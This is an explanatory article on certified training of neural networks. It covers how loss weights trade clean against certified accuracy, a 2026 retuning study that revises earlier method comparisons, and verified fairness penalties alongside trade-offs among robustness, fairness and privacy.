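Certified training puts a verifier's bounds into the training loss. This makes the network easier to prove robust but lowers its clean accuracy, the share of undisturbed test images that it classifies correctly. The penalty weight sets the balance between clean accuracy and certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. In 2026 a systematic search over weights and other settings overturned several published conclusions based on single configurations.

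### The weight between clean and verified loss, 2018 to 2025

In their 2018 work on interval bounds, Gowal and colleagues trained on

$$\kappa L + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{ver}},$$

where $L$ is the loss on clean images and $L_{\text{ver}}$ the verified loss. They lowered $\kappa$ from 1 as the box around each image grew. It can even fall to 0, because the verified loss already contains the correct label.

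CROWN-IBP (2019) added a second weight that moves training from a linear relaxation to plain intervals. Later papers shortened these schedules, and some dropped the gradual move away from the clean loss. SABR (2022) and MTL-IBP (2023) use attacks in place of the clean loss. SABR controls the balance through the box size $\tau$, and MTL-IBP through the weight $\alpha$.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, most researchers adjusted these settings by hand until one configuration compared well with the previous best, and most papers omit what the settings were tuned for. De Palma and colleagues tuned for the highest sum of clean and certified accuracy. Mao, Balauca and Vechev searched a grid of up to 250 configurations for their 2025 benchmark, CTBench, and tuned for certified accuracy alone.

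### A search for the whole front

Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for the Pareto front of clean and certified accuracy. They varied the weights together with the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the strength of the attacks and the radius of the training box, which may be larger than the radius in the test. For each method and benchmark, the search

1. fits a statistical model that predicts both accuracies for untried settings, with an estimate of its own uncertainty,
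2. picks the settings with the largest expected improvement to the front,
3. trains a network with them and estimates its certified accuracy from fast bounds, and
4. repeats this for 100 networks in each of three separate runs.

They merged the three fronts and ran α,β-CROWN on the best networks for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The main comparison covered plain interval bounds (IBP), CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, all using the same seven-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) and Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds). The table compares CTBench's results with those of a retuned configuration from each front. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in per cent.

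| Images and radius | Method | CTBench | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| | SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
| | SABR | 52.7 / 35.3 | 56.1 / 34.3 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
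| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.8 / 19.8 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.4 / 22.1 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| | SABR | 30.6 / 21.0 | 42.1 / 27.4 |
| | MTL-IBP | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

Clean and certified accuracy both rose in nine of the twelve rows, though sometimes only trivially. SABR gained the most, with increases of 11.5 points in clean accuracy and 6.5 points in certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. CTBench was itself an attempt at fair and careful tuning, so earlier settings had left considerable room for improvement.

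Poor tuning had also exaggerated the progress from older methods to newer ones. In CTBench, MTL-IBP led CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255 by 11.2 points in clean accuracy and 7.3 in certified accuracy. After retuning, the leads are 3.5 and 3.6 points. At 8/255, IBP and MTL-IBP certify almost the same share of images, and MTL-IBP's lead in clean accuracy shrinks from 5.8 to 3.2 points. On Tiny ImageNet, however, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy grew from 7.9 to 9.1 points. The paper's abstract describes earlier advances as "less pronounced than assumed", which fits the results at the larger radius much better than those at the smaller ones.

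Much of the gain for the two older methods, IBP and CROWN-IBP, comes from $\kappa$. IBP did better when the clean loss had more influence for longer than in earlier work, and the pattern for CROWN-IBP was similar. Later papers had stopped varying $\kappa$, the weight that mattered most for these methods.

### What a comparison at one weight hides

On Tiny ImageNet, CTBench reports that MTL-IBP beats SABR by 5.4 points in clean accuracy and 6.8 points in certified accuracy. After retuning, SABR has higher clean accuracy, but MTL-IBP still has higher certified accuracy, so the choice depends on which of the two a developer values more.

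The same split appears on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but MTL-IBP's advantage in certified accuracy is only 0.1 points in the table, far less than the variation between training runs. At 8/255 the split disappears, and all four methods contribute to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP are ahead where clean accuracy is high, and SABR and MTL-IBP are ahead where certified accuracy is high, but the differences are modest throughout. On handwritten digits at radius 0.3, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP perform almost equally well.

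If one configuration is worse than another on both measures, that doesn't show that its method is worse, because a different weight might reverse the result. If each configuration is better on one measure, the two may lie on the same Pareto front, in which case the comparison doesn't show which method is better. Using the same numerical weight for both methods doesn't help, because $\alpha = 0.5$ in MTL-IBP and $\tau = 0.5$ in SABR have different effects. The comparison of differentiable logics at one fixed gradient ratio has the same weakness.

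Varying only the weight recovers much of the front if the other settings are already good. Kaulen and colleagues trained MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 with 20 values of $\alpha$ between $10^{-6}$ and 1, keeping the other settings that De Palma and colleagues had found by expert tuning. When evaluated with fast bounds, networks from the full search were competitive with those from the sweep at both radii and beat some of them at 2/255. For a method with well-tested settings, a sweep of 20 runs is therefore a reasonable substitute for a full search of 300.

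The retuned figures are optimistic too. The search tuned on the test images, as is common in this field, and trained each candidate only once, which favours lucky runs, although the standard deviation over three repeats was at most 0.5 points. When the team tuned on separate images at 2/255, every front was strictly worse. Part of the drop may come from having fewer images left for training, but published accuracies in this field are probably too high. The search may also have missed better settings, because the fast bounds are an imperfect guide. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, their ranking of the final networks had a correlation of only 0.33 with the full verifier's.

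Verification took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP's networks and 1,585 for SABR's at that radius. Reducing the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 gave the same fronts in 208 and 227 hours, respectively. Comparing methods evidently requires much less verification than obtaining the last few proofs for each network.

### Learning from a network that resists attacks

Networks trained only against attacks have better clean accuracy than certified ones, but verifiers can prove very little about them. Two papers from 2026 use such a network as a teacher. A student network learns to imitate it while a verified loss keeps the student's bounds tight.

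CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), adds a penalty to CC-IBP, the method that averages an attack's score differences with their verified bounds. The penalty is the squared distance between the student network's internal values and its teacher's just before the last layer, computed with the same mixture of attack and interval bounds as CC-IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one teacher had a clean accuracy of 88.2 per cent and withstood attacks on 73.3 per cent of images, but the verifier certified only 1.2 per cent of a sample. Its student reached 81.6, 70.7 and 64.4 per cent respectively.

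AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, compares the networks' final probabilities instead and does not use the teacher in the verified loss. The next table compares both methods with CC-IBP and with two retuned methods without a teacher. The CC-IBP and CC-Dist figures are averages over six runs.

| Images and radius | CC-IBP | CC-Dist | AD-CERT | Retuned SABR | Retuned MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
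| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8 / 63.5 | 81.6 / 64.4 | 79.2 / 65.1 | 82.0 / 64.1 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1 / 34.9 | 55.2 / 35.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 54.2 / 35.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3 / 26.5 | 43.9 / 27.6 | 40.1 / 28.2 | 42.1 / 27.4 | 39.8 / 30.7 |

CC-Dist improved both clean and certified accuracy over CC-IBP at the two smaller radii, by more than the 95 per cent confidence intervals. At 8/255, only the gain in clean accuracy exceeded them. In De Palma's experiments on a reduced version of ImageNet, clean accuracy also rose from 26.4 to 28.6 per cent, and certified accuracy from 13.6 to 14.1 per cent.

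Retuning, however, achieved about as much on CIFAR-10 without a teacher. At 2/255, SABR's retuned result is within half a point of CC-Dist's on both measures. On Tiny ImageNet, CC-Dist's clean accuracy is still 1.8 points higher than SABR's, but MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is 2.5 points higher than AD-CERT's at nearly the same clean accuracy. Melis and colleagues describe their certified accuracy as the best for ReLU networks, but they compared it mostly with CTBench's figures. A teacher may still help if CC-Dist and AD-CERT are tuned as thoroughly, which would take the same 300 runs.

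Their direct comparison of the two distillation methods shows the same problem. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.2 per cent and CC-Dist 59.8 per cent, but CC-Dist ran with a different teacher and with settings chosen for AD-CERT. In De Palma's own experiments, CC-Dist reached over 64 per cent, so most of the 5.4-point lead comes from the set-up.

On Tiny ImageNet, Melis and colleagues lowered $\alpha$, AD-CERT's weight on the verified loss, from 0.05 to 0.0005. Clean accuracy rose as the weight fell, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped sharply. Weights above the one that maximized certified accuracy therefore make both accuracies worse, so they are a poor choice whichever accuracy matters more. At 2/255, raising CC-Dist's weight on imitating the teacher steadily increased clean accuracy, while certified accuracy rose to a maximum and then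 declined.

### CertiFair's two fairness penalties

Fairness experiments use much smaller networks, because the verifier has to compare pairs of people across the whole input space. For CertiFair, Khedr and Shoukry mostly trained networks with two hidden layers of 20 units. The datasets were Adult (predicting high income), German (credit risk), Compas (reoffending) and Law School.

The experiments used two penalties. For each person in the training data, the local penalty bounds the worst prediction loss over everyone similar to that person. The global penalty uses the product network to bound the difference in scores over pairs from the whole domain. The objective is $(1-\lambda)L + \lambda R$, with $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 0.95 for the local penalty and between 0.005 and 0.1 for the global one.

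To measure fairness, they split the input space into one part for each combination of categorical attributes and report the percentage of parts in which the verifier found no unfair pair. The strict version of the property counts two people as similar if they differ only in the sensitive attribute. The wider version also allows small differences in numerical attributes such as age. Each cell below gives the percentages without a penalty, with the local penalty and with the global penalty, in that order.

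| Similar people | Dataset | Accuracy | Parts certified as fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Adult | 84.6 / 83.3 / 82.3 | 1.8 / 95.3 / 97.9 |
| | German | 75.3 / 69.7 / 72.7 | 14.8 / 82.7 / 92.6 |
| | Compas | 68.3 / 63.8 / 65.1 | 47.2 / 100 / 100 |
| | Law School | 87.6 / 86.7 / 84.9 | 34.2 / 86.5 / 70.1 |
| Wider | Adult | 84.6 / 83.8 / 82.3 | 6.4 / 61.9 / 100 |
| | German | 75.3 / 70.0 / 73.0 | 8.6 / 86.4 / 95.1 |
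| | Compas | 68.3 / 63.2 / 65.1 | 47.2 / 100 / 100 |
| | Law School | 87.6 / 78.7 / 79.9 | 6.9 / 78.5 / 51.9 |

The "96 %" improvement in fairness reported in the abstract matches the first row, where the global penalty raised the certified share from 1.77 to 97.86 per cent, a gain of 96 percentage points on one dataset and one property. The certified share counts parts of the input space, not people, so a combination of attributes that nobody has counts as much as one that thousands share. A single unfair pair is enough to fail a part.

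The starting figure of 1.77 per cent therefore sounds worse than it is. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) tested ordinary training on the same census data by changing each test person's race or sex, and the decision stayed the same for over 96 per cent of people. Its network was different from CertiFair's, but both results could easily hold for one network, because most parts can contain unfair pairs even when few people belong to one.

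The opposite mistake is also possible. In another test on Adult, Khedr and Shoukry found that a network could be certified as fair near 100 per cent of the data points but in only 66 per cent of the parts of the whole input space.

#### The effect of the fairness weight

For German, they repeated the training with eight weights on the global penalty, using the wider property.

| $\lambda$ | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.0007 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
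|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 74.3 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 73.0 | 72.6 | 66.3 |
| Parts certified (%) | 8.6 | 14.8 | 13.6 | 66.7 | 82.7 | 95.1 | 98.8 | 100 |

Between 0.0007 and 0.01, certified fairness rose by 81 points while accuracy fell by two. Gaining the last 1.2 points of fairness lowered accuracy by over six points. The test set has only 300 people, so one point of accuracy is three people, and the small differences in the middle of the table are meaningless. A developer who tried only 0.0005 and 0.05 would have concluded that the penalty either does little or ruins the classifier.

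#### Does the global penalty push towards a constant output?

The bound in the loss also covers dissimilar people, so an exact bound would equal the difference between the highest and lowest scores the network can give anyone. A small example shows how strongly penalizing this difference pushes the network towards giving everyone the same score.

Suppose half of all applicants have high incomes and repay 80 per cent of the time, while the rest have low incomes and repay 20 per cent of the time. The network looks only at income and gives the two groups scores of $p$ and $1-p$. It treats people who differ only in sex identically, so the correct penalty is zero. The training objective is nevertheless

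$$(1-\lambda)\big[-0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p)\big] + \lambda\,(2p-1),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{0.8-p}{p(1-p)} = \frac{2\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

Without the penalty, $p = 0.8$, the true rate. The score for high incomes falls to 0.797 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 0.76 at $\lambda = 0.1$, and from $\lambda = 0.375$ upwards the score is 0.5 for everyone. The penalty does push scores towards a constant, but with an exact bound the push would be slight at the weights in the experiments and would not change any decisions in this example, because $p$ stays above 0.5.

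The German results are worse than this calculation suggests, since accuracy already collapsed at $\lambda = 0.05$. This is probably because the bound over the whole domain is loose, which makes the penalty larger than the true range of scores. Khedr and Shoukry don't give the share of positive decisions for that run, so it is unclear whether the network had begun to give nearly everyone the same answer.

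They do give it for the main experiment, precisely because a constant classifier is trivially fair. On Law School with the wider property, the global penalty cut positive decisions from 21.5 to 9.1 per cent, as one would expect from a push towards a constant. The local penalty, which keeps the similarity condition, left them at 25.0 per cent and certified far more parts. Khedr and Shoukry attribute the weak global result to the network's limited capacity, but the missing condition may be at least as important. There was no comparable collapse on the other three datasets. (They also describe the gain in fairness on Law School as 55 per cent. Their table gives 45 points.)

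### SMiLE: penalties followed by repair

CertiFair trains a network and then measures the share of the input space on which the network is fair. SMiLE, by Francobaldi and colleagues, penalises counterexamples through dual ascent and then repairs the network until a solver proves that no violations remain.

In each counterexample, the internal values of the worst pair of inputs lie exactly on the simple limits that SMiLE places around them. Training with a penalty on this pair could therefore remove it by moving one limit slightly, and the solver would immediately find a nearly identical pair. To prevent this, the method records which limits the pair touches and moves the pair along with them, so the penalty disappears only when the violation does.

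The team trained 39 networks, each for a single property, and proved that every final network satisfied its property. The penalty was rarely enough on its own. Small violations usually remained after the main training phase, and the repair phase removed them while changing the parameters as little as possible.

#### Monotonicity

Nine networks were trained to fit curves of the form $y = x + a\sin(bx)$, with the requirement that their outputs never decrease as $x$ increases. By design, eight of the nine curves violate this requirement because they fall in places, more steeply as $a$ and $b$ grow. Every network met the requirement, but some loss of accuracy was unavoidable on those eight curves because a function that never decreases can't follow a curve downwards.

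#### Robustness

Fifteen networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit is a zero. Each network's scores for any two images had to differ by at most a tolerance $\epsilon$ if the images' pixels differed by at most a given radius. This requirement covers all possible images, including random noise. If a network meets it, a score further than $\epsilon$ from the decision threshold guarantees that the label stays the same within the radius, without running a verifier. CROWN-IBP, the comparison method, trains for robustness only around the training images. The table gives percentages for three of the five radii, with SMiLE's results averaged over three tolerances.

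| Radius | Ordinary training: clean / under attack | CROWN-IBP: clean / verified | SMiLE: clean / verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.6 / 99.5 | 100 / 99.9 | 98.8 / 97.6 |
| 0.05 | 99.6 / 90.4 | 99.7 / 99.2 | 97.9 / 94.3 |
| 0.10 | 99.6 / 66.8 | 99.6 / 99.0 | 95.9 / 90.6 |

SMiLE trained in about half the time (7,717 seconds on average, against 14,138) and needed 0.03 seconds to classify and certify 1,000 images, against 11.2. But at the largest radius, its verified accuracy is hardly better than that of a network that always answers "not a zero". Such a network would be perfectly robust and score around 90 per cent on both measures, because only about one digit in ten is a zero.

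#### Fairness

On Compas, Law School and a dataset of crime rates, Francobaldi and colleagues limited how much a person's score may change with race. For each dataset, they trained five SMiLE networks with different limits and five CertiFair networks with different weights. SMiLE's predictions were more accurate, and its scores usually changed less when the researchers switched the race of people in the test data.

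The choice of weights may have put CertiFair at a disadvantage on Law School. The comparison used weights from 0.025 to 0.125, whereas the original CertiFair experiments used 0.01 for that dataset. The best weight may differ because the networks differ, but a front that starts at two and a half times the original weight probably misses CertiFair's most accurate networks.

The strength of SMiLE's guarantee also depends on the limit. On Law School, the limits ranged from 1 to 5, measured on the raw score before its conversion to a probability. A network can provably respect a limit of 5 and still change an applicant's raw score from $-2.5$ to $+2.5$ because of race, which raises the probability from 7.6 to 92.4 per cent. The strictest limit on Compas, 0.2, allows the probability to change by at most five percentage points.

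### Guarantees without a penalty

A much simpler way to satisfy the strict fairness property is to delete the sensitive attribute from the input. A network that never receives a person's race gives the same score whatever the race is, and no verifier is needed to prove it. Khedr and Shoukry correctly object that discrimination may continue because other attributes can reveal the missing one, but the strict property permits the same discrimination because it holds those other attributes fixed. CertiFair, SMiLE and correct-by-construction training all omit this baseline from their comparisons, so their experiments can't show that a penalty achieves the strict property while losing less accuracy than deletion. The wider property is a better test because deletion does not address small differences in age or income.

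Zhang and Sun use a different method that comes close to deleting the sensitive attribute. They start from a network with tiny random parameters, which a verifier can prove fair in 2 to 38 minutes. During training, they randomly replace the sensitive attribute in some examples. They argue that the parameter updates then favour no group on average, so the network stays fair and needs no verification afterwards.

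A condition that holds only on average does not guarantee fairness. Take the score $vx + ws$, where $x$ is income, $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for sex, and $w$ starts at 0. The derivative of the score with respect to $w$ is $s$, so it cancels over the two sexes, as one of the paper's conditions for a fair update requires. In a batch of 64 examples with random signs, though, the contributions seldom cancel exactly, and $w$ becomes slightly positive or negative. Anyone with $|vx| < |w|$ then gets a different decision depending on sex. In the paper's main theorem, the updated network is only "expected to be individually fair", although the paper later treats fairness as proved.

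In all nine tests on six datasets, changing the sensitive attribute altered none of the trained networks' decisions in the test data. Accuracy fell by at most half a percentage point except on Compas, where it fell from 72.5 to 67.8 per cent, and training took about 2 per cent longer than usual. But Zhang and Sun ran the verifier only on the untrained networks, so the evidence for the trained ones comes from testing a sample of people.

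DeepSaDe, the neural-network version of a method called SaDe, does guarantee that the trained network satisfies the required properties. According to Francobaldi and colleagues, training repeatedly calls a logic solver to choose parameters for which the property holds on every input. The drawbacks are that training depends on this solver and that DeepSaDe handles only properties that concern one input at a time, such as the ACAS Xu rules, so it cannot enforce fairness or monotonicity.

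Other methods build the guarantee into the architecture. SortNet limits how much any change in the input can change the output, whatever values the parameters take. In the figures that Melis and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it certifies 40.4 per cent of images with a clean accuracy of 54.8 per cent, while AD-CERT certifies 35.8 per cent. At 2/255, SortNet certifies 56.9 per cent and AD-CERT 65.1 per cent, and on Tiny ImageNet SortNet certifies 18.2 per cent and AD-CERT 28.2 per cent. SortNet's limit applies everywhere, including places where the property doesn't require it, and at small radii this restriction lowers certified accuracy more than a penalty does.

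## Experiments with several properties in one loss

SMiLE, CertiFair and most certified training methods fit each network to one kind of property, so their results can't show what happens to one property when training penalises another. Experiments that combine properties mostly rely on averages over data or on attacks instead of verified bounds. Many report trade-offs, but these don't always mean that the properties themselves conflict.

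### Safety properties left out of the loss

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated surgical robot to pull fat away from a kidney and expose a tumour. The robot first approaches the tumour and then lifts the tissue. In both phases its tool must stay inside a safe workspace, and eleven properties describe the limits of that workspace. At each step the tool can move half a millimetre along each axis or stay still. During training, they subtracted a fixed penalty of 1 from the reward whenever the tool left the workspace or touched an organ. They used the verifier only after training, to measure the share of the input space on which each policy broke each property.

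The team compared six policies. One was trained with penalties for all eleven properties, one with none, and three with different subsets. The sixth was an early version of the all-properties policy, saved after 400 epochs. The table gives violation rates in per cent. For the three policies trained with subsets, an asterisk marks each property that was penalised in training.

| Limit | No penalty | All | All, early version | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Policy 6 |
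|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach, lower x | 91.4 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 0.0* | 14.0 | 86.7 |
| Approach, upper x | 7.6 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 0.0* | 51.2 | 7.0 |
| Approach, lower y | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0* | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Approach, lower z | 61.5 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.3* | 40.0 |
| Approach, upper z | 29.8 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0* | 32.3 |
| Lifting, lower x | 11.3 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 100.0 | 1.6* |
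| Lifting, upper x | 20.7 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0* | 0.0 |
| Lifting, lower y | 75.0 | 0.0 | 81.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0* |
| Lifting, upper y | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.7 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 0.0* |
| Lifting, lower z | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 36.7 | 0.0* |
| Lifting, upper z | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0* |
| Average | 27.0 | 3.1 | 39.3 | 14.5 | 19.7 | 15.2 |

Pore and colleagues write that the three partly penalised policies never violated the properties they had trained on, but their table shows violations of 14.3 per cent for Policy 5 and 1.6 per cent for Policy 6. Violations of the other properties were much more common. They suggest "compensatory behaviour", in which improving a policy on some properties makes it unsafe on others, but say this needs further investigation.

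The rates should be compared with those of the policy trained without penalties, and this comparison only partly supports their explanation. The three policies have 22 violation rates for properties they were not trained on. Six are higher than without any penalty, ten are lower and six are the same. Five of the six increases are large, such as Policy 5's rise from 11.3 to 100 per cent on the lower x limit while lifting. But Policy 4, which was trained only on limits for the approach, eliminated violations of the lower y limit while lifting. Each column describes a single policy, with no spread over repeated runs, so chance may explain some of these changes.

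The properties don't appear to conflict. A tool that stayed still at every edge of the workspace would satisfy all of them. The policy trained on all eleven had no violations of nine of them, and it exposed the tumour about as well as the policy trained without penalties (0.41 and 0.42, respectively, on the paper's scale). Leaving a property out of the loss is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so some violations of it are unsurprising.

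### Prediction, fairness and privacy

Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, combined three objectives. Their generator network rewrites each person's data, a predictor makes the decision from the rewritten data, and a discriminator tries to infer the person's sex. The generator minimises

$$\alpha L_{\text{prediction}} + \beta L_{\text{fooling}} + \gamma L_{\text{fairness}}, \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma = 1.$$

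The fooling loss falls as the discriminator becomes less certain. The fairness loss is the difference between the average scores of men and women. This is a version of demographic parity, which requires the share of positive decisions to be the same in each group.

Ekanayake and colleagues say that naive weights were unstable because the three objectives interact strongly through shared parameters and adversarial training. The discriminator keeps learning while the generator changes, so a weight that works early in training may be wrong later. They therefore searched for the weights in an outer loop of 50 updates, which raise each weight according to its loss's share of the total. They report that this was 16 times faster than a grid search on the smallest dataset and over 50 times faster on the largest. However, the weights must add up to 1, and only 231 of the grid's $21^3 = 9{,}261$ points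 meet that requirement.

The update rule also works differently from the paper's description. It uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so all three weights rise by the same amount on the first update, whatever their losses' shares of the total. In the paper's example, the weight on a fairness loss that makes up 60 per cent of the total instead gets a step about four times as large as the others.

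The next table shows averages over the five most accurate of 50 runs, after a filter that favoured runs with a gap of at most 5 percentage points and an attacker accuracy of at most 65 per cent. The attacker is a separate model that guesses a person's sex from the predictor's output.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Gap in labels (points) | Gap in predictions (points) | Attacker's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
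| Adult (income) | 83.2 | 19.5 | 1.6 | 67.2 |
| Gender Pay Gap (wages) | 91.7 | 14.6 | 1.4 | 65.4 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 67.1 | 14.1 | 3.6 | 54.8 |
| German Credit (credit risk) | 81.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 62.7 |
| MEPS (health care use) | 97.6 | 11.9 | 12.6 | 57.2 |

On four datasets, the predictions were far more even across groups than the labels. On MEPS they were slightly less even, although the paper says the method found the optimal trade-off there. Accuracy and parity do conflict on this dataset. In each group, the share of positive predictions can differ from the share of positive labels by at most that group's error rate. If the groups are equally large, removing an 11.9-point gap therefore requires an overall error rate of at least 5.95 per cent. But a simpler baseline that added random noise to the data achieved a much better compromise, with 94.3 per cent accuracy and a gap of 1.8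 points, close to the best this bound allows. The attacker's accuracy was only three points higher against this baseline.

The privacy figures also need care, because the paper treats 50 per cent attacker accuracy as ideal. About 81 per cent of the people in COMPAS are men, so an attacker who always guessed "man" would be right that often without learning anything. With the noise baselines, attacker accuracy on COMPAS is about 80 per cent, which the paper counts as poor privacy.

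### Fairness measures that conflict with each other

"Fairness" covers several different requirements. Rahman, Pan and Foulds (2025), in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework*, define eight measures by combining three choices:

- **Individuals or groups.** The measure compares matched pairs of people or group averages.
- **Merit or parity.** It compares only people with similar qualifications, or it treats differences in qualifications as a result of past injustice and corrects for them.
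- **Everyone or only true positives.** It covers all predictions or only people whose correct label is positive, a requirement called equal opportunity.

Each measure is a ratio of the disadvantaged group's predicted probabilities to the other group's, with 1 meaning parity. Stakeholders assign a weight $w_m$ to each ratio $R_m$, and training minimises $L - \lambda\sum_m w_m R_m$. As written, the formula still rewards increases in a ratio above 1, so a high ratio on one measure could offset a low ratio on another. The ratios in the case studies all stayed below 1.

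The sweeps vary two weights at a time. In the case studies, one weight applies to individual fairness among true positives with similar merit, a preference that Rahman and colleagues attribute to public safety advocates or health care providers. The other applies to group parity over everyone, which they attribute to civil rights organisations or public health officials. They inferred these preferences from the literature rather than asking stakeholders.

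| Dataset | Weights, individual / group | Individual ratio | Group ratio | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 92.6 |
| | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 95.7 |
| | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 96.3 |
| MEPS | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 84.7 |
| | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 85.1 |
| | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 85.4 |

The group and individual measures conflict, and the trade-off is uneven. On MEPS, moving most of the weight to the group measure raises the group ratio by 0.03 but lowers the individual ratio by 0.15. The COMPAS accuracies look too high. CertiFair's ordinary network reached 68 per cent on a dataset also called COMPAS, so one of the inputs here may encode the label.

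In a few cases, including COMPAS, moving the last part of the weight to the group measure made both ratios worse. Rahman and colleagues leave this for future work. Both ratios can worsen even with perfect optimisation if the prediction loss improves enough to compensate.

Some conflicts between fairness measures follow from arithmetic. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, write the gap in positive decisions between two groups as

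$$D = \pi_0 E + (1-\pi_0)F + (\pi_0 - \pi_1)(t_1 - f_1).$$

Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the shares of each group whose correct label is positive. $E$ is the gap in true positive rates, $F$ is the gap in false positive rates, and $t_1$ and $f_1$ are those two rates in group 1. If $E$ and $F$ are both zero, $D$ is zero only if the groups have equal shares of positive labels or the classifier can't tell positives from negatives. On Adult, the shares of positive labels differ by 19.5 points. If a classifier found 60 per cent of high earners in both groups and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of everyone else, $|D|$ would be $0.195 \times 0.55$, or about 11 points.

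Similar side effects also occur in methods that add no penalty to the loss. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) applied four correction methods to ten trained language models and found that reducing one kind of bias often affected others, such as religious or professional bias.

### What robustness training does to fairness

Rivas and Frank also trained income classifiers on Adult against attacks that change six numeric inputs, such as age and weekly working hours. For some classifiers, they used multipliers to enforce a limit on the squared difference between men's and women's average scores on the attacked data. The classifiers did not receive sex as an input. The table gives percentages for a small neural network, averaged over three runs, first on clean data and then under the strongest attack. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy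 on everyone else. Each gap is the men's rate minus the women's rate.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Gap in positive decisions | Gap in true positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.3 / 62.8 | 18.6 / 24.2 | 8.0 / 6.4 |
| Against attacks | 77.5 / 74.2 | 18.3 / 18.9 | 8.7 / 9.9 |
| Against attacks, limit 0.015 | 74.3 / 71.1 | 10.0 / 9.6 | −8.7 / −9.8 |

Attacks widened the decision gap. Robustness training prevented about 90 per cent of that increase, but barely changed the gap on clean data. Adding the fairness limit roughly halved the gap, and the network was still more accurate under attack than the ordinary one. But the limit also reversed the gap in true positives, so the network found a larger share of high earners among women than among men. With the tightest limit, 0.005, the decision gap under attack fell to 2.9 points, while the gap in true positives reached −22.5 and balanced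 accuracy fell to 67.0 per cent.

Most of the narrowing came from fewer positive decisions for men. At a limit of 0.015, the share of men who received a positive decision fell by 6.4 percentage points, while the share of women rose by 1.8. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that eight other methods for tabular data also narrowed gaps by lowering one group's rates and raising the other's.

Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* that resistance to attacks on accuracy and resistance to attacks on fairness reinforce each other, because both kinds of attack often push a score in the same direction. For example, lowering the score of a qualified person in the disadvantaged group can both cause an error and widen the gap between groups. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023), an earlier version, shows that this overlap covers only some combinations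 of group and label. The theorem concerns how fair a classifier remains under attack, so it is consistent with Rivas and Frank's finding that the gap on unattacked data hardly moved.

Individual fairness is even closer to robustness. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that a common definition, under which similar people must get similar scores, is a form of global robustness. Limiting how quickly the output can change as the input changes helps with both, provided the limit also covers changes to the protected attribute.

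Robustness training can also treat classes unequally. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness* (Ma, Wang and Liu) describes large differences between classes in both clean and robust accuracy after such training. According to *GF-Score* (2026), research in 2021 documented that robust accuracy can vary by over 30 percentage points between classes. Average certified accuracy can therefore be high while one class has little protection. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) adds a penalty to raise the certified accuracy of the worst class. Its certificates come from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, rather than from bounds on the network's layers.

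### What fairness training does to robustness

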